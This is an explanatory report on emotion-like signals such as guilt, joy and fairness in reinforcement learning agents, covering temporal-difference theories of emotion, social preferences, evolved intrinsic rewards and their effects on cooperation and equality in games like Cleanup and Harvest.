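# Emotion-like signals in reinforcement learning agents and their effect on fairness and cooperation

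## What is an emotion-like signal in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Some researchers give these agents an emotion-like signal, which is a quantity modelled on an emotion that the agent computes for itself and that changes what it learns or does. Examples include a penalty that works like guilt, an error signal that works like joy, and a slowly moving average that works like a mood. These signals are defined only by their function, so the term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything, and none of the experiments with these agents tests for feeling.

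Much of the older work concerns a single agent navigating a maze or keeping its battery charged. The signals become more interesting when several agents share a world, because agents that each maximise their own reward often ruin a resource they all depend on. People avoid this outcome fairly often, and guilt, envy and sympathy may be part of the reason. Whether artificial counterparts of those emotions make artificial agents cooperate and share what they gain is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires some formal definitions.

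### Learning from reward

At each time step the agent is in some state s, such as a square of a maze. It takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a numerical reward r. The agent picks its actions according to its policy, which usually gives a probability for each action in each state. It looks for the policy with the largest return, meaning the sum of its rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of the same reward now. Discounting matters for cooperation because the benefits of restraint tend to arrive late.

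The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from there onwards. The agent has to estimate these values from experience. The common method, which Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) set out in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, is temporal-difference learning. Before a step, the agent's forecast is V(s). After the step it has a reward in hand and a forecast for the new state, which together make a better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′). The gap between the two estimates is the temporal-difference error:

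δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then adds δ, multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate, to V(s). The Q-learning algorithm does the same for Q(s, a), the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. Many agents in multi-agent research are actor-critics. The critic learns values in much the same way. The actor is the policy, and training makes an action more probable if its results were better than the critic predicted.

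### Joy and distress as forecasting errors

The simplest emotion-like signal is the temporal-difference error, which the agent already computes to learn. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) proposes that joy is a positive error, when the situation has just become better than the agent expected, and distress is a negative error, when it has just become worse than expected.

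Suppose an agent finds an apple worth 1 on each of its first three visits to a state, and the episode ends after each visit. The agent starts with a value of 0 for that state and a learning rate of 0.5. Over the three visits, the prediction error falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, while the value rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. On the fourth visit the apple is missing, and the error is −0.875. The "joy" therefore fades as the reward becomes familiar, and a missing apple produces "distress" even though the environment has imposed no penalty.

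In the same theory, hope and fear are errors that arise in anticipation. An agent with a model of its world can simulate future events, and the simulation produces errors too. Broekens gives the example of his wife holding their six-year-old son at the edge of a ravine. She imagines him falling, which produces a negative error, so she holds him firmly. The boy does not look ahead, so he feels no fear. Broekens distinguishes all these emotions from mood, which lasts longer and does not respond to any single event.

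An earlier model used slightly different formulas. Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, computed joy as

J = (r + V(s′) − V(s)) × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the action leads to the state in which the agent ended up. The second factor makes surprising events count for more, and an outcome that was certain yields no joy whatever it pays. Hope and fear were simply the value of the current state, positive or negative. They ran an agent through a maze and checked whether the signals behaved as psychologists describe the emotions. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants. Joy habituated under repetition, fear died away over time, and more randomness in the task made joy and distress more intense. They could not confirm another expected pattern, in which lower expectations reduce hope and intensify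 joy or distress.

The two accounts of fear can disagree about the same agent. When an agent has fully learned that its position is bad, the value is negative and the 2014 formula gives fear. The 2018 theory gives none, because the agent has no further bad news to anticipate. This kind of ambiguity is widespread. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens gives the example of the sense of control. One could compute it as the difference in value between the present situation and the next, which reflects how completely the agent has learned its world, or as the spread between the best and worst values available next, which reflects freedom of choice. He finds both equally plausible. Jacobs and colleagues hold that a signal deserves its label to the extent that it behaves like the emotion, which seems the right standard for this report. It is a demanding one, and calling a term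 in a formula "guilt" does not show that the term meets it.

Every agent that learns by temporal differences has the error δ, so calling it joy doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Moerland and colleagues class the model of Jacobs and colleagues among those in which the emotion has no effect on learning or choice, though it may still help a human observer follow what a robot is doing. The signals relevant to cooperation are those that a designer adds to the ordinary learning process and that change it.

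### Where a signal can enter

One place the signal can act is the reward. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from the signal, as Moerland and colleagues found in a large group of the papers they surveyed. In every such case, the designers added it to the extrinsic reward from the environment. Some robots, for example, are rewarded when their overall well-being improves, so food brings no reward once the energy store is full. Changing the reward changes the values the critic learns, and the policy changes with them.

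A signal can also enter one step later, in the weight of a policy update. An actor-critic multiplies each adjustment of its policy by a coefficient, usually the advantage, which measures how much better things went after an action than the critic expected. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that a designer can add a term to this coefficient without changing the reward or the critic. This keeps errors in the signal out of the critic. However, the term must depend on the action to affect the expected update. A term that is the same for every action cancels out on average and acts only as a baseline.

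An emotion-like signal can also change how much an agent explores. A learner has to try actions that look inferior, in case its estimates are wrong. A common rule picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is called the temperature. With two actions valued at 1 and 0, the agent picks the higher-valued one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.25, and 56% at 4. Several mood models use the signal to raise or lower τ, which changes how widely the agent searches but not its objective.

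Finally, the signal can be part of what the agent observes. The agent then learns a value Q(s, a, e) that depends on the emotional state e as well as on the surroundings. In the social robot Maggie, one of the cases in the survey, fear replaces the dominant drive in the state description when it arises, and the robot learns from experience a separate set of action values for when it is afraid. In this design, fear carries no reward or penalty of its own.

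Shared terms can hide these differences. Two agents may both have "fear", but if one treats it as a penalty to avoid and the other as a condition to recognise, there is no reason to expect them to behave the same way. The survey gives other reasons for caution. Most of the papers it covers tested a single agent in an environment the researchers had built themselves, many left out details needed for replication, and Moerland and colleagues found no case in which one group had reproduced another's emotional test scenario. Reproducing test scenarios is easier in research on cooperation because the field has a small set of common games.

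### Social dilemmas

The best-known of these is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. A player receives more by defecting whatever the other does: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way receive 1 each, when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

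The Stag Hunt is a milder problem. Suppose a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, while hunting stag yields 4 each if both do it and 0 to a hunter who does it alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since no one gains by deserting a partner who is certain to hunt stag, but so is mutual defection. The obstacle to cooperation is lack of assurance rather than temptation, because a hunter does better on average with stag only if the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt it too (4 × 0.75 = 3).

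*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines a social dilemma in a way that covers both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and any number of players. All players must prefer general cooperation both to general defection and to being the only cooperator, exploited by the others. The game must also involve greed, fear or both. Greed means that a player gains by defecting when most of the others cooperate, and fear means that a player gains by defecting when few of them do. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both properties, while the Stag Hunt has only fear. The strict definition of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate, requires greed as well as fear, so it excludes the Stag Hunt.

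In matrix games such as these, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but in a sequential social dilemma it has to discover a cooperative course of behaviour over many time steps while the other agents are also learning. Hughes and colleagues trained agents in two grid-world versions of this dilemma, each with five players. Each agent sees only a 15 by 15 window of squares around itself, and each apple gives a reward of 1.

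In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, and waste that builds up in a river some distance away slows their growth. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow. The episode starts just above that level, so no one can eat until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and it works only at close range, so the cleaner has to leave the orchard while the others stay and eat. This is a public goods problem because some agents must give up reward to provide what all of them use.

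Harvest requires restraint because an eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the chance of regrowth per time step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. If the number of nearby apples stays constant, regrowth takes an average of 20 steps with three or more nearby and 200 with only one. Once an area has no apples left, none grow there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent that leaves the last apple gives up a guaranteed reward now for a later one, and another agent may take the apple anyway.

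In both games, an agent can fire a beam that reduces its own reward by 1 and the reward of the agent it hits by 50. Agents can therefore punish defectors, but doing so greatly reduces the group's total reward.

Hughes and colleagues tested by experiment whether these games are dilemmas, since the description alone cannot show it and nobody can write down all the possible policies and compare them. They altered the games to force some players to cooperate or defect, for instance by taking away the ability to clean, then trained the agents and plotted the rewards a cooperator and a defector received for each number of other cooperators. The curves satisfied the definition of a dilemma. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) later used Cleanup and HarvestPatch in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. HarvestPatch is a variant of Harvest with separate patches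 of apples, each of which is permanently depleted once its last apple is gone, so results from "Harvest" do not always come from the same game.

### Social preferences

Most of the signals researchers have tried in these games are social preferences, which are terms in an agent's objective that depend on how the other agents are doing. One example is inequity aversion, which subtracts a penalty when the agent has less than others (envy) and another when it has more (guilt). A second example is social value orientation, which comes from social psychology.

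McKee and colleagues explain the idea with a distinction from interdependence theory, an account of how people behave when their outcomes depend on one another. The "given" payoff matrix contains what the rules of the game pay. Each player transforms it, according to how much the player cares about the others, into an "effective" matrix, and acts on that. To build this into a learning agent they compute a reward angle,

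θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

An agent that earns everything while the others earn nothing is at 0°, one that earns as much as the others on average is at 45°, and one that earns nothing while they prosper is at 90°. The agent's social value orientation is the angle it aims for, θ*, and its utility is its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target:

U = r − w × |θ* − θ|

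The weight w sets the strength of the preference. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those with 45° prosocial and those with 90° altruistic.

Mohamed and colleagues use the same name and also an angle, but a different formula. They weight the agent's own outcome by cos φ and the others' average outcome by sin φ, then add the sum to the agent's reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that this difference is larger than it looks.

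If the player's objective is the weighted sum alone, cooperating with a cooperator gives 3 cos φ + 3 sin φ and defecting gives 5 cos φ, so cooperation is better when tan φ exceeds 2/3, or φ exceeds about 34°. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5 sin φ and defecting gives cos φ + sin φ, so cooperation is better when φ exceeds about 14°. At 45°, the player therefore cooperates whatever the other does and no longer faces a dilemma.

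With the target formula, also at 45°, mutual cooperation still yields 3 and mutual defection 1, because equal rewards draw no penalty. When one player exploits the other, both miss the target by 45° and lose the same amount. If that penalty is greater than 2, defecting against a cooperator yields less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, however, defecting is still better, because it yields 1 and cooperating yields less than 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes something like a Stag Hunt, with two equilibria, and if both agents start by defecting, neither gains by switching alone. The label "prosocial, 45°" therefore fits both an agent whose reward depends on the total, as in the first formula, and one whose reward depends on the ratio, as here.

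### Why these terms change what the agent pursues

Designers of single agents often add extra reward merely to speed up learning, and they do not want the extra reward to change what the agent finally does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, established when this is safe. The addition must have the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. An agent in a maze might have a potential that rises towards the exit. A step forward then earns a bonus, a step back costs about as much, and the agent cannot profit from walking in circles. Over a whole run the discounted bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each term cancels part of the one before, and in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. Since every policy starts from the same state, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and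 the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form may make an inferior policy optimal, unless one knows more about the problem.

A modified form of the result holds for groups. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) showed in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based reward shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria when there are several learners. It may still change which equilibrium the agents reach.

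This guarantee is of little use in social dilemmas. The single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection, and shaping that preserves the equilibria leaves it in place. Such shaping might help two agents in a Stag Hunt settle on the stag, since a good equilibrium already exists there, but it cannot make cooperation stable where it was not stable before. A social preference can, as the calculation above shows, but only because it falls outside the safe form.

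Guilt illustrates why an emotion-like signal generally changes the best policy. Suppose that the state includes each agent's total so far, and let the potential be minus the amount by which one agent is ahead. A shaping reward built on this potential would penalise that agent when its lead grows and reward it when the lead shrinks. These penalties and rewards would cancel, leaving the best policy unchanged. A guilt penalty instead applies at every step for as long as the lead lasts. The sum of these penalties depends on what the agent does, so an agent that minimises them is pursuing a different goal from the one defined by the environment's reward.

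The guilt penalty is meant to change the agent's behavior, but it doesn't guarantee that the new behavior will be good by the standard of the original game. An agent can lower its guilt by helping the others get more apples, or by eating fewer apples itself, which benefits no one. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure extrinsic rewards, because the agent's own total already includes the penalty.

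### Measuring cooperation and fairness

The usual first measure is the collective return, which is the group's total reward over an episode. It does not reflect how that reward is distributed among the agents. Some papers divide the total by episode length, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N, Hughes and colleagues compute it as

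E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The equality measure is 1 when all returns are the same and falls as they spread out. Mohamed and colleagues add two measures: the lowest return of any agent, which shows whether any agent is doing badly, and Nash welfare. In its plain form, Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the N returns, which is the Nth root of their product. For a given total, it is highest when the returns are equal, and it also rises with the total.

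The following invented cases, each with five agents, show how the measures come apart.

| Returns | Collective return | Equality | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10, 22.5, 22.5, 22.5, 22.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 0, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

In the case with returns of 0, 25, 25, 25 and 25, the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of agents sum to 200 and the denominator is 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000, so equality is 0.8. Equality is this high even though one agent has received nothing and Nash welfare is zero. It is higher still in larger groups. If one of N agents gets nothing and the rest share equally, equality is 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 in a group of ten. In Cleanup, the agent with nothing may well be the one that cleaned the river. The bottom row shows a separate weakness,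 which is that equality is perfect when everyone is equally poor.

In its plain form, Nash welfare is zero whenever any agent's return is zero, regardless of what the others earn. Mohamed and colleagues soften this by adding 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1 afterwards. Under that version, the agents with 0, 25, 25, 25 and 25 score about 12.6, still well below the 20 of an equal split. Interpreting a low score therefore requires knowing which version a paper uses. Fines can also make returns negative, because a hit from the beam subtracts 50. The equality formula then stops being meaningful, since the total in its denominator may be negative or close to zero.

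The period over which returns are measured also matters. If agents take turns at cleaning, each episode looks unequal although nobody loses out over time, so a measure taken one episode at a time cannot distinguish turn-taking from a permanent division into cleaners and eaters. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before computing any measure, so that turn-taking counts as fair and a permanent division does not.

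## How are emotions turned into rewards, by design or by simulated evolution?

A penalty for guilt or a bonus for novelty changes which policy is best for the agent. Designers of single agents usually want to avoid that, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a reason for doing it on purpose. They distinguish between the reward an agent learns from and the measure an outsider uses to judge its performance, which they call fitness, by analogy with biology. An animal's evolutionary fitness depends on its offspring, yet no animal receives a reward for each grandchild. It has hunger, pain and curiosity instead, which steered its ancestors towards behaviour that happened to produce offspring.

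### The best reward for a limited agent

Take an agent with a given learning algorithm, a set R of reward functions it could have, and a range of environments it might find itself in. Give it one reward function r, place it in an environment drawn at random from the range, and let it learn for its whole lifetime. Everything that happens makes up a history h, and a fitness function F turns the history into a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score:

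r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

The reward r* can differ from fitness itself because real agents learn slowly and observe little of their environment. An agent without these limits would do no better with r* than with a reward equal to fitness.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness increases by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking does not itself increase fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and compared the agents' average fitness over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

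The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. Fitness depended a good deal on the size of the penalty, peaking at 0.04 and falling on both sides. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate too little because the reward for not being thirsty was so high.

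A learner with unlimited time would not need the penalty. Water leads to food, so Q-learning would eventually give drinking a high value even if only eating were rewarded. The penalty probably helps because the agent would otherwise take much of its life to learn that drinking is valuable. The agent still has to learn where the food and water are, since their locations differ from one environment to the next.

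Their other experiment produced something closer to curiosity. The grid held two boxes, and an agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives and ate at nearly full speed as soon as food appeared, while agents with fitness-based rewards first had to learn that opening boxes could get them food.

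Most of the later work on emotion-like signals relies on this justification for intrinsic rewards, which also explains why potential-based shaping is not enough. Sequeira, Melo and colleagues point out in *Emerging Social Awareness* that an agent's limitations can make its formally optimal policy a poor one, and that shaping leaves that policy in place. An intrinsic reward can give the agent a different policy to aim for.

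The argument supports whichever reward raises the fitness measure F, but Singh and colleagues leave F almost entirely open. This is harmless with one agent, but with several, someone has to decide whether F measures the agent's own return or the group's. A reward that is optimal for the group may badly harm the agent that has it.

### Appraisals as ingredients

Emotions are one place to look for good rewards. Appraisal theories in psychology explain an emotion by the evaluations that produce it. Anger, for example, follows when a person judges that a situation harms their goals, that somebody is responsible, and that they themselves have at least some power. Moerland and colleagues observe that such theories describe the structure of emotions well but explain little about where the appraisals come from or what emotions are for. In the optimal-reward framework, one possible answer to both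 questions is that appraisals exist because agents that reward themselves according to them do better.

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2011), in *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built this idea into a learner. They turned four common appraisal dimensions into features of the reward, using quantities such as novelty, goal relevance and control that an agent can compute from its own history of learning. The reward is a weighted sum,

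r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

where each φ is one signal and each θ is its weight. The designer chooses the signals, and a search then finds the weights that give the highest fitness. Even the designed route therefore leaves part of the work to optimisation. An agent whose world keeps changing might end up with a large weight on novelty, and one in a stable world with almost none.

A learning agent already keeps most of the records needed for an appraisal. For instance, it can judge novelty from how often it has visited a state. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) derive three further appraisals from temporal-difference learning: goal relevance, goal conduciveness (whether an event helps or hinders the goal) and power. Their definitions apply to any task that reinforcement learning can solve. They wanted to explain human emotion rather than improve an agent, so they tested their model by predicting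 people's emotions in vignette studies, which use short descriptions of situations.

Rewards based on appraisals can work in more environments than a reward for a particular object. Moerland and colleagues note that a reward for food can never occur in a world without food, whereas curiosity depends on the agent's history and can arise anywhere. In *Learning by Appraising* (2014), Sequeira, Melo and Paiva argue that emotions can guide the design of general-purpose rewards, which help agents overcome the limits of their perception. For example, an agent that sees only the square it stands on cannot see that its prey has moved, but a reward that declines in familiar places will keep it searching.

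These appraisals all concern an agent's dealings with its surroundings. An agent could appraise novelty and control very well and still strip an orchard bare, because neither appraisal refers to other agents.

### Rewarding an agent for letting another eat

*Emerging Social Awareness* adds signals that depend on other agents. Sequeira and colleagues borrowed from Dörner's PSI, a psychological theory in which agents satisfy a need for affiliation through signals of social acceptance. They put two agents in a small grid where food was the only source of fitness. At each step, an agent received an extrinsic reward of 1 if it was full and −0.15 if it was hungry. It became hungry after 30 steps without food. Two social signals could be added to this extrinsic reward.

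Both signals apply only when the agent is at a food source and was the last of the two to eat. The internal signal is then +1 if the agent refrains from eating and −1 if it eats, whether or not anyone is there to notice. It stands for the agent's own standards. The external signal has the same values but also requires the other agent to be on the same square and trying to eat, so it stands for the other's approval or disapproval. The total reward is

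r = θF φF + θe φe + θi φi

with F for the extrinsic reward, e for external and i for internal. Sequeira and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the highest fitness summed over both agents, and compared the result with a pair that learned from the extrinsic reward alone.

The experiments used three set-ups. The first had one food source, and after each meal the agent that had eaten restarted close to it and the other far away, so the last to eat could easily eat again and starve the other. The second had two food sources, enough for both agents. The third had one food source and both agents started equally far from it, but one was stronger and always won when they tried to eat at the same time. The totals are averages over 100 runs of 100,000 steps.

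| Set-up | Best weights (F, e, i) | Total fitness with best weights | Total fitness, extrinsic reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,355.8 | −4,029.9 |
| Two food sources | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,969.9 | 13,629.1 |
| One source, one stronger agent | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019.2 | 441.7 |

An agent that went hungry all its life would score about −15,000, so a pair can have a negative total even when one of them eats well. With the social signals, the agents shared. In the first set-up, this is because a second meal in a row adds 0.33 for being full but the internal signal subtracts 0.33, so the agent gains almost nothing by eating again, while waiting at the food brings 0.33 a step until the other agent arrives. Where food was plentiful, the search dropped the internal signal and fitness rose by only 2.5%.

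The stronger agent shared even though it did not need its partner's goodwill. It did so because Sequeira and colleagues chose the weights that maximised the pair's total. A search on behalf of the stronger agent alone would have had no obvious reason to put 86% of the weight on social signals. The researchers compared two socially motivated agents with two selfish ones but did not test a mixed pair, so the experiment does not show what happens to a sharer whose partner takes every meal.

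In *The Influence of Social Display in Competitive Multiagent Learning*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva had competing agents exchange social signals that affect their rewards. These signals come close to describing the solution. "Do not eat twice in a row" is a rule for taking turns, so an agent rewarded for following it needs to discover very little about cooperation. An appraisal of fairness would be more general, since it would define only what a good outcome is and leave the agents to find a way of reaching it.

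### Well-being and fairness in one emotion

Ordinary learners in a social dilemma drift towards mutual defection. In *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas*, Yu, Zhang and Ren (2013) gave their agents two appraisals, one of individual well-being and one of social fairness, derived an emotion from both, and used it as intrinsic reward. They found that agents behaved differently depending on how the two appraisals were related, and that cooperation emerged only under certain circumstances.

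A simple example shows how the relation between two appraisals can matter this much. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Let well-being be the agent's own payoff, and call an outcome fair if the payoffs are equal. (These rules are for illustration and are not the ones Yu and colleagues used.)

If well-being takes priority and fairness only breaks ties, the agent defects just as it would with no sense of fairness, because defecting always yields a higher payoff and there are never any ties.

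If fairness takes priority and well-being breaks ties, the agent prefers a payoff of 3 each to an unequal payoff of 5, so it cooperates with a cooperator. Against a defector it defects, because mutual defection, at 1 each, is fair and being exploited is not. This makes the dilemma something like a Stag Hunt, as the target version of social value orientation did. Adding fairness to an agent may therefore achieve nothing, and even where it works, it can make cooperation possible without making it certain.

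The follow-up, *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), placed the agents on networks, where each one interacts only with its neighbours. The agents had a cognitive layer and an emotional layer, and had to learn from local experience. They could reach high levels of cooperation, but again only under certain circumstances, and both the shape of the network and the differences between agents had a large influence. One would expect this in the fairness-first example, because an agent that does best by matching its neighbours will cooperate in one part of a network and defect in another, depending on who those neighbours are and how they started.

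Both studies therefore suggest that an emotion built from well-being and fairness can lead learners to cooperate, but only if the designer combines the two well and the social setting suits the combination. Researchers are still looking for good combinations. For example, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026) combine a preference for others' welfare with one for fairness in sequential social dilemmas. Instead of choosing by hand, designers can use a search to determine what the agent should find rewarding.

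### Breeding reward functions

The studies above start with emotions and test whether they help. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) instead searched for the signals that helped an agent most, then checked whether those signals resembled emotions.

Their method was genetic programming, which breeds formulas much as a farmer breeds animals. The first generation consisted of agents with different reward functions, built from information such as the number of visits to a state, the value of an action or the estimated distance to a goal. Each agent hunted prey in grid worlds that it could only partly perceive, and its fitness was the number of prey it caught. The fittest survived. The others had their formulas altered by mutation, which makes a random change, and by crossover, which swaps pieces between two formulas.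 After the process converged, Sequeira and colleagues examined the best formulas and extracted five signals:

- fitness, the extrinsic reward the agent expects from an action
- value, the long-term return it expects from an action
- advantage, how good an action is compared with the best one available
- predictability, the probability that an action leads to a given state
- novelty, which enters as a negative measure of how new a state is to the agent

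They then tested the signals beyond the worlds that had produced them, in larger and more complex environments modelled on Pac-Man. A search for good weighted sums of the five signals found ones that guided the agent better than the extrinsic reward alone. They also compared the signals with the major dimensions of appraisal theory, which are novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases, power and coping, and a social dimension, and concluded that the signals have properties that "can be related" to how people and animals appraise events.

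The transfer to Pac-Man is good evidence that the five signals carry useful information. It is much weaker evidence that emotions do, because Sequeira and colleagues compared the signals with appraisal theory themselves, after seeing the results. The search's inputs also make some resemblance to emotions likely. A search that can use visit counts will tend to produce something like novelty if familiarity matters at all, and one that can use action values will tend to produce something like pleasantness.

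A more modest interpretation of this result is that evolution rediscovered useful quantities that learners already compute, and that appraisal dimensions are broad enough to fit them. Value and advantage are standard quantities in reinforcement learning, and Sequeira and colleagues say that four of the signals rely on information most learning algorithms already use. Almost any adaptive system has to answer "How good is this for me?" and "Have I seen this before?" in some form. That may be why emotions involve these questions, but the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a loose match between the terms of appraisal theory and those of reinforcement learning.

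A stricter test would be to set the criteria for a match in advance and apply them to both the successful and the discarded formulas. If the discarded formulas resembled appraisals just as often, the resemblance would mean little. One could also compare the signals with human data, as Zhang and colleagues did with their model. None of the five signals refers to another agent, so none corresponds to the social dimension of appraisal. The hunter was alone in the grid and had no use for such a signal.

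### Evolving motives in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran an evolutionary search where other agents do matter. They used Cleanup and Harvest with five players, and gave each agent the reward

r = rᴱ + u(f)

where rᴱ is the extrinsic reward and u(f) is an intrinsic reward that depends on how all five players are doing. A tiny neural network computes u:

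u(f) = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

The vector f holds one number for each player, with the agent's own number always first. W combines the five numbers into two sums, and b shifts each sum up or down. The function σ then replaces any negative result with zero, and v weights the two results and adds them. Depending on its parameters, the network can reward an agent when others prosper, punish it when they do, or switch from one to the other at some threshold. Evolution sets the parameters, without any built-in instruction to favor kindness.

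Players receive apples at different times, so f cannot simply use their current rewards. The retrospective version uses a decaying sum of each player's past rewards, e ← 0.975e + rᴱ, in which an apple eaten 40 steps ago still counts for about 0.36. The prospective version uses the future reward that each player's critic predicts.

Agents learned from the combined reward within each episode by ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues simulated evolution over many episodes with population-based training, in which weaker members of a population of 50 copy the parameters of stronger ones with small random changes. They measured strength by extrinsic reward only, so a reward network could not succeed just by giving its agent large intrinsic rewards.

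Without any reward network, this procedure failed badly. The group's total reward settled at 0 in Cleanup, where nobody cleaned and no apples grew. In Harvest it settled at about 400, which is what agents get by grabbing apples as fast as they can.

When Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own reward network and assigned players to groups at random, the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without the networks, and only moderately better in Harvest. Evolutionary theory predicts this. An agent whose network rewards cleaning spends its time at the river while its companions eat the apples. It ends the episode with fewer apples than they do, so its network dies out, even though a whole group of such agents would have done well.

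Wang and colleagues found two ways around the problem. The first was assortative matchmaking, which groups cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. In Cleanup they ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode, and in Harvest by how far their returns fell below the group's average. Agents with their own reward networks did very well with this matchmaking, because cleaners shared their apples with other cleaners. Matchmaking without reward networks was no better than the baseline, because none of the agents had a motive to clean.

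Matchmaking needs a reliable measure of who cooperates, which the experimenters supplied. Agents would not normally have such a measure, and the one for Harvest is crude because an agent that is bad at finding apples also ranks as cooperative.

The other solution was to evolve the reward networks separately from the policies. In each episode, Wang and colleagues drew five policies and a single reward network, which all five players shared. They judged each policy by its own player's return, but the reward network by the whole group's return. Because the players shared a network, none could gain an advantage from having a more selfish reward than the others. With random matchmaking and the retrospective features, these agents did as well as those under assortative matchmaking and as well as agents with the hand-set inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

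The prospective version generally performed worse and was less stable than the retrospective one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward network helps little until the critics have learned to predict well, whereas a record of past rewards is accurate from the start. In Harvest, agents with the prospective version also fined one another more often and ended up less equal. The retrospective version gave very high equality in Harvest. In Cleanup, equality was lower and varied over training even when the group did well.

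These results are better evidence about cooperation than the prey-hunting study, because the failures are as informative as the successes. The same network, with the same information about others, had almost no effect under one kind of selection and resolved both dilemmas under another. Its capacity to express concern for others was therefore not enough; that concern also had to benefit the unit that selection acted on.

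It also means that the shared networks did not evolve altruism out of self-interest. Wang and colleagues selected them for collective return, so it is not surprising that they raise it. Their experiments have no comparison group in which each agent receives the group's total reward, which would help to show how much the evolved network contributes beyond the goal the researchers had set. It might contribute a lot, since an agent rewarded with the group's total has difficulty learning which of its own actions made a difference. Wang and colleagues argue that evolved rewards ease a related difficulty by turning distant consequences for the group into immediate rewards, but they did not test that explanation separately.

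The evolved parameters give some idea of what the networks computed. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in v fell close to zero, which leaves a single sum. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple preference in which other agents' rewards are rewarding in themselves. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Such a network can, for example, make others' rewards pleasant up to a certain level and unpleasant above it. This would fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that agents in Harvest needed to guard against others taking too many apples.

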